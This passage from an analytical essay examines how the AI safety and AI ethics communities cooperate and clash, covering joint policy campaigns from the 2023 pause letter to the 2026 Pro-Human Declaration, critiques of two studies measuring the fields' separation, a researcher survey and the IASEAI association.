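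The industry and its allies tried again to have state laws overridden. Congress declined to do so in December, and President Trump then signed an executive order against the laws, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). In 2026 his administration proposed a national framework that would severely limit the states. The institute puts the industry's 2025 spending on the issue at hundreds of millions of dollars.

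Opponents of the ban now had to say what they wanted instead. The institute and three other groups organised a letter asking Congress for a law that would protect workers from discrimination, surveillance and lost livelihoods, and leave states free to go further. The signatories included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress.

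The pause letter had asked presentists to support the futurists' highest priority. Three years later, the organisation that wrote it was supporting a presentist programme, including worker protections, which the "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter had also called for. The later letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. By May 2026, Congress had not passed the law it asked for.

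### From the superintelligence statement to the Pro-Human Declaration

The Future of Life Institute repeated its own main demand in a one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be "done safely and controllably". A short introduction mentioned the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity first and extinction later.

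The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusually varied group of signatories, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Their reasons also differed. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was concerned about human rights and inequality, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of companies that "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies". The announcement names nobody from DAIR or the AI Now Institute. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

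The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) records the main argument against the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst formerly in the Trump administration, thought that any real prohibition would need a global authority with dangerous powers, and that researchers could hardly show superintelligence to be safe if nobody was allowed to work towards it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a short statement, and it also explains why such a statement can attract so many people, since they have not yet had to agree on the definition.

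In March 2026 the institute and dozens of other groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer text with 33 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how they wrote it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. One principle repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Others oppose monopolies and would give people power over their data, protect children from manipulative chatbots and make developers liable for defects. Unions and the consumer group Public Citizen endorsed the declaration alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence.

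Meredith Whittaker also endorsed the declaration, which would outlaw superintelligence, although she had earlier called existential risk a "ghost story". She may not have changed her mind about the danger. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy loses nothing by prohibiting it, and the declaration's attacks on corporate power are close to what she has argued for years.

The declaration resembles a trade more than a search for overlap. Each group gets the principles it cares about and accepts the rest. This is much easier in a declaration, which can always add another principle, than in a legislature, which has time for only a few bills. Even so, none of the 33 principles is about discrimination, the harm Crawford began the argument with in 2016. The conservative members might not have accepted one, or perhaps nobody pressed for it. DAIR and the AI Now Institute did not endorse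 the text.

### Comparing the campaigns

| Campaign | Demand | AI safety side | AI ethics side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Future of Life Institute organised it | Gebru, Bender and Mitchell rejected it but shared some of its aims | No pause |
| EU AI Act, 2023–24 | No exemption for developers of general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute argued for this | DAIR and AI Now researchers argued for it separately | The Act covers these developers |
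| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety tests and audits for the largest models | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode sponsored it | Mozilla and Hugging Face objected | Governor vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 in 2025 |
| Federal ban, 2025–26 | Let states keep their AI laws | Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the ban | AI Now opposed the ban | Congress rejected it twice, and the president issued an order against state laws |
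| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibition until safe and publicly supported | Future of Life Institute organised it | Little visible support until Whittaker endorsed the same demand in 2026 | No prohibition |

Campaigners relied mainly on two of the four strategies. The European campaign tried to get agreement on measures, the fight over the federal ban united people against a shared opponent, and SB 1047 and the Pro-Human Declaration involved some of both. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the movement behind the declaration "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". Hardly anyone appealed to Baum's distinction between people who care about society and people who care about AI for its own sake. Mutual respect did not come first either, since Gebru and the institute wanted the same change to European law within weeks of a very public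 insult.

The two clearest successes were defensive. In Brussels the factions wanted to keep developers from escaping a new law, and in Washington to keep companies from escaping state laws. An exemption gives people with different fears the same reason to object. Suppose a state has one law against biased hiring software, which only presentists value, and one on dangerous capabilities, which only futurists value. A federal ban on state AI laws would cancel both, so each faction would oppose it to protect its own law. But if the state had time to pass only one of the two laws, the factions would compete over which.

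Defensive campaigns succeed more often partly because proposals are easier to block than to pass, whichever factions are involved. In Congress, a proposal must pass both chambers, so its opponents need to win only once. In California, SB 1047 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it.

Coalitions also formed in support of proposals, and some were larger. But they tended either to leave the details open, as with the superintelligence statement, or to lose allies when the details were specified, as with SB 1047. Mozilla agreed that European law should cover general-purpose models, but would not accept the duties in California's bill once it thought they would fall on people who share their models freely.

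### How much lasted

Some cooperation has continued across several campaigns. Encode and Economic Security California Action worked on both California bills. Encode also endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, as did the Economic Security Project, Economic Security California Action's parent organisation, and Encode signed the letter about workers. SAG-AFTRA supported both SB 1047 and the declaration. Vardi signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line of it, and endorsed the declaration three years later.

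Those who have joined the futurists are mostly campaigners, unions and individual academics. The research organisations at the centre of the original quarrel have kept more distance. DAIR and AI Now have opposed the same exemptions as the futurists without joining their declarations, and Mozilla and Hugging Face stopped supporting the common cause when it extended to open models. Data & Society is an exception, since it signed a letter that the Future of Life Institute later joined, but the letter was about protecting workers, so Data & Society did not have to accept any futurist beliefs.

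Campaigning together on one issue at a time may be the most durable form of cooperation available. The factions don't have to resolve their wider disagreements, and a group can support one campaign and oppose the next. This approach is less useful when a new proposal needs a quick response, because the organisers have to rebuild the coalition each time.

### Whether unity made the difference

These campaigns give only limited support to the assumption that a united front has more influence. The European campaign succeeded although the two sides never united. SB 1047 failed despite a broad coalition, and the superintelligence statement, which had perhaps the broadest coalition of all, has not produced a prohibition. The content of each campaign's demands seems to have mattered more than the breadth of its support. A rule that makes companies document their models burdens them far less than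 a halt to their main project.

Other causes could also explain the successes. ChatGPT had made general-purpose models impossible for European lawmakers to ignore, and Gebru and her colleagues had seen reports that the Parliament was already considering obligations for developers before they published their brief. In Washington, senators had their own reasons to defend the states. Nobody has studied what lawmakers would have done if one faction had stayed silent, so we cannot credit the successes to unity.

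There is better evidence that open division gives opponents material to use. CalChamber put dissenting academics in its headline. After the pause letter, Reuters and Fox Business ran stories about experts attacking a campaign that had cited them. Mowshowitz thinks people then used the letter for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. But he blames the letter's flawed demand, so the other side's reply was only part of the trouble.

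Stix and Maas may therefore be closer to right about the harm of fighting than about the benefit of a united front. If so, the factions could gain a good deal by not attacking each other's campaigns, as in Brussels, where they asked for the same thing in separate documents. But a coalition that expected Mozilla to keep quiet about SB 1047 would have been asking it to let through a law it believed would do real harm.

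## Whether the two research communities have moved closer

Campaigners can sign the same letter even if the researchers they rely on never read each other's papers. Two recent studies measured how far apart the research communities are, one by examining who writes papers together and the other by examining how each field's papers treat the other field.

### Who writes papers with whom

In December 2025 Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller released *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained any of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

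Roytburg and Miller used one list of safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and another of ethics terms, such as "gender bias". They called a paper pure if all its terms came from one list and mixed if they came from both, and they classified each author by combining the scores of that person's papers. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection.

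Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, as the share of co-authorship links that join two researchers from the same field. It was 83.1 per cent. Some of these links would occur by chance, so they compared the network with two random versions. In one, they shuffled the field labels among the researchers but kept the links. In the other, they kept each researcher's number of links but reconnected them at random. The real network was significantly more divided than either. Their separate figures for the two fields imply that chance alone would put only about half of the links within a field.

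However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51 per cent, were mixed, meaning that their papers included both safety and ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller write that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. An author whose papers contain only safety terms can't have written one with an author whose papers contain only ethics terms, because their joint paper would have to meet both conditions. Every link between the fields must therefore include at least one mixed author, whom the calculation must have assigned to one side. The published percentages are also consistent with each other only if there were just two groups. Many of the "same-field" links probably join people who have published on both subjects.

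The method also inflates homophily. Suppose two researchers write a paper on fairness together, and each has one other paper in the collection. The joint paper makes up half of each person's record, so it pulls both towards the ethics side. Shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors and the papers that determined their labels.

However, the mixed label is applied loosely. Somebody with ten papers on reward hacking counts as mixed if one of them mentions "data privacy". The lists also debatably treat "explainability" as a safety term, although AI ethics researchers have long wanted explanations for people whom an algorithm turns down. The share of researchers who really work in both fields is probably well below 51 per cent, but it is unlikely to be tiny.

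According to the study's abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and found that 88.1 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. The figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and 77.0 per cent when they rewired the co-authorship links. Nearly all of this concentration would exist even if the labels meant nothing, because a few prolific people connect most of the others in most co-authorship networks.

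They also call the connections fragile, because 58 per cent of the chains passed through the top 1 per cent of authors at first and none did after the 100 best-connected people were removed. But 1 per cent of 4,564 is about 46 people, all of whom were among the 100 removed. The share also fell to zero at the same point in the random networks.

The length of the chains is better evidence of distance. This table gives the share of author pairs that a chain of a given length can connect.

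| Links in the chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of cross-field pairs, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if field labels were random, so there is a real gap between the fields. But within five links, an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author. AI ethics appears to be a loose collection of groups, and some of its distance from AI safety comes from the weak connections among ethics authors.

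Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years into one network, so their results don't show whether the fields are converging. They also left out preprints, where much AI safety research appears.

### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the text of papers to study what researchers think of a field they don't work in, which co-authorship can't show. For AI ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from the field's two leading conferences since 2018. For AI safety, they gathered 1,780 papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The papers run up to July 2025.

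In the latest version of the study, a language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The study classified papers that scored 3 or more on both as critical bridging and papers that scored low on both as disengagement. It classified papers with high engagement and low integration as radical confrontation, and those with low engagement and high integration as compartmentalized coexistence.

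| Mode | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 papers |

For every confrontational paper, there are about 100 disengaged papers and nearly two bridging ones. Someone who read only these papers would see little sign of the dispute.

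AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to be confrontational. Some argued that fears of losing control of AI assume that AI works, when many systems in use do not. This fits Häggström's impression that demands that the other side be silent came mostly from AI ethics. But only 26 of the ethics papers were confrontational, so they don't represent the whole field. Forty per cent of safety papers mentioned the other field, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers. Most of these mentions were superficial.

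The scores can't detect a deliberate refusal to engage, though the word "disengagement" suggests one. A paper on how to stop attackers from planting a hidden flaw in a model scores low on both scales because it is about something else. A fairer test would include only papers on problems that both fields study, such as how to explain a model's decisions, and measure how many ignore relevant work by the other side.

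The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but some of the rise came from their deferring to the model.

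Their sample included every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the nearly 3,400 it had classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, up to about 3 per cent of the rest, or roughly 100 papers, could be wrong. The share of papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own could then be about 7 per cent rather than under 5. The differences between the rarer modes are therefore uncertain, but the main finding that most papers don't discuss the other field still holds.

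### Where the fields meet and where they don't

The fields engage with each other most often over what values an AI system should have. Roughly 30 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. The pattern was similar for reward modelling, a technique that trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Bridging papers typically used a safety technique like this to address an ethical question, such as whose values the system should follow. Confrontational papers expressed doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

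The same subject therefore produces both the best cooperation and the sharpest conflict. Working on shared problems won't keep disagreements about worldviews hidden, because researchers trying to align an AI with human values soon have to ask which humans they mean.

The two fields hardly engage with each other on robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or someone attacks it. A fifth of disengaged papers dealt with robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers did. If bridging papers had covered it as often as disengaged papers, about twelve would have done so.

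Researchers in the two fields can learn from each other even about robustness, because safeguards can interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic have also biased them against marginalized groups. For example, a filter trained to block insults may also block the names of the groups that people insult. A safety team that had never read any fairness research could make this mistake in good faith, even if the two fields were on good terms.

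Researchers in both fields also doubt the tests that companies use to show that AI is safe. About three quarters of the papers in the three rarer modes, from either field, questioned what such evidence can establish. An ethics paper complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper found that a method meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. Both papers make the same complaint. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what tests can prove is the largest opportunity to bridge the two fields. Such an account would also give the factions something to agree on before they argue about which tests to run.

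The findings on public oversight are less encouraging. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discussed topics such as independent audits and incident reports, compared with only one of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics and seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. The ethics researchers who care most about making companies answer to the public may therefore be the least inclined to cooperate with AI safety, although both factions usually support audits. The numbers are small, and a second language model assigned these themes without an independent check.

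### The quarrel outside academic papers

Academic papers are a poor source of evidence about quarrels, because reviewers and editors discourage insults and a conference paper takes months to appear. Neither study's collection of papers would include Bender's post about the "schism", Hinton's television interview or the reply to the pause letter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have missed fast-moving disputes on social media and on AI safety forums such as LessWrong. They add that private funding, lobbying and international politics, which they did not study, may be the main causes of radical confrontation.

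Safety researchers' low rate of confrontation may partly reflect this choice of sources, which excludes the forums where much of their informal argument happens. A dismissive remark there about "pet issues" would not be counted.

A few dozen prominent people can keep the public quarrel going by giving journalists and lawmakers hostile quotations, while thousands of other researchers rarely think about the other field or mention it in their papers. A truce among those few dozen people would make campaigns easier, but it would do little for a safety team that doesn't know about fairness research, because that team was never part of the quarrel.

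The quarrel might also cause some of the silence. A young researcher who has watched colleagues attack each other online may avoid the subject, in which case mutual respect would help more than the papers suggest. Neither study can test this, because a paper whose author avoided a topic out of fear looks the same as one whose author never thought of it.

Roytburg and Miller argue that the separation spreads to policy. They say the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics ignored catastrophic risks. They exaggerate about the safety report, which has a section on bias. But if officials get their advice from one community at a time, the lack of communication between researchers could affect policy even without a public fight.

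### What researchers say gets in the way

Asking researchers directly can reveal reasons they don't give in their papers. *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and grouped them by discipline, which only roughly matches the split between safety and ethics.

Technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. The difference did not seem to come from opposed goals. One interviewee said the difficulty was simply finding the right people, and that connecting experts in human-centred AI with those interested in it "is not easy".

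The disagreement over methods was also milder than it sounds, because both groups preferred studies that involve people. Sociotechnical researchers preferred them by an estimated 0.74 points, and technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points weaker. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more such work than they were doing.

When the team asked what stopped them, lack of time scored highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Fear of damaging their careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee had lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, while another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. A safety researcher who never runs a study with the people an AI system affects may lack the money rather than object to the idea.

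These questions concerned studies with human participants rather than cooperation between the factions, so the answers can't show how much hostility matters. Some interviews still revealed prejudice. One technical researcher suspected that people in AI safety look down on traditional academia. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and building AGI planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. If the disguise worked, a count of papers would miss the thesis's engagement with those questions.

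Money and introductions are easier to provide than a shared worldview. If these interviewees are typical, a fund for joint studies might do more to bring the fields together than another appeal for civility. But the study probably missed the most hostile researchers, so it may overstate the importance of practical obstacles.

### A shared association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which began in 2024 with Stuart Russell as its president, is a direct attempt to give the two communities a shared institution. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar IASEAI held in January, reports that the association had 136 affiliated organisations from more than 100 countries, relied on volunteers and accepted no corporate gifts. Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)*, a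 summary of a video, mentions several thousand individual members. Neither is a strong source, so these numbers are rough.

The association has attracted people whom the futurists' campaigns did not. Crawford, who made the distraction claim famous, took part in its first conference. The association's Community Committee includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group whose director sits on the association's council. Mitchell helped write the hostile reply to the pause letter. Luccioni gave a popular talk in 2023 called "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", which Roytburg and Miller cite as a sign of how open the divide had become. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate.

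Mitchell is therefore helping to guide a body that depends partly on funding from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and a notice with the same title (2026) lists another $1.95 million. Refusing corporate money answers the presentist worry about technology companies, but not the worry that AI safety's donors will set the agenda.

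Stellar Moments reports policy priorities for 2026 that draw on both sides' concerns. They include people's right to know whether they are talking to a machine, privacy in conversations with AI, protecting children from emotional dependence, limits on autonomous weapons, and a ban on systems that copy themselves or give advice on biological weapons. Discrimination is missing from the list, as it was from the Pro-Human Declaration.

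The association held its first conference at the OECD in Paris in February 2025, just before the international AI summit there. Attendance was free but by invitation only, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. In Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee recalls many speakers warning that AI was advancing faster than governments' efforts to manage its risks. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action.

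More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. AI ethics was visible in the programme. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms where one speaker presented an index of AI and human rights. Even so, some researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* found the conference tilted towards AI safety.

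The way the conference is organized may be part of the problem. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there, point out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics into separate tracks. People can spend three days there and hear only from their own field. In the Robbers Cave experiment, shared meals and films similarly failed to bring the two groups together.

Roytburg and Miller propose sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also want joint benchmarks. A model might have to both resist users' attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and treat different groups fairly, so that a team couldn't pass by improving one at the expense of the other. The association publishes its conference papers, so anyone could count how many have authors from both fields and check whether the number rises from year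 to year.
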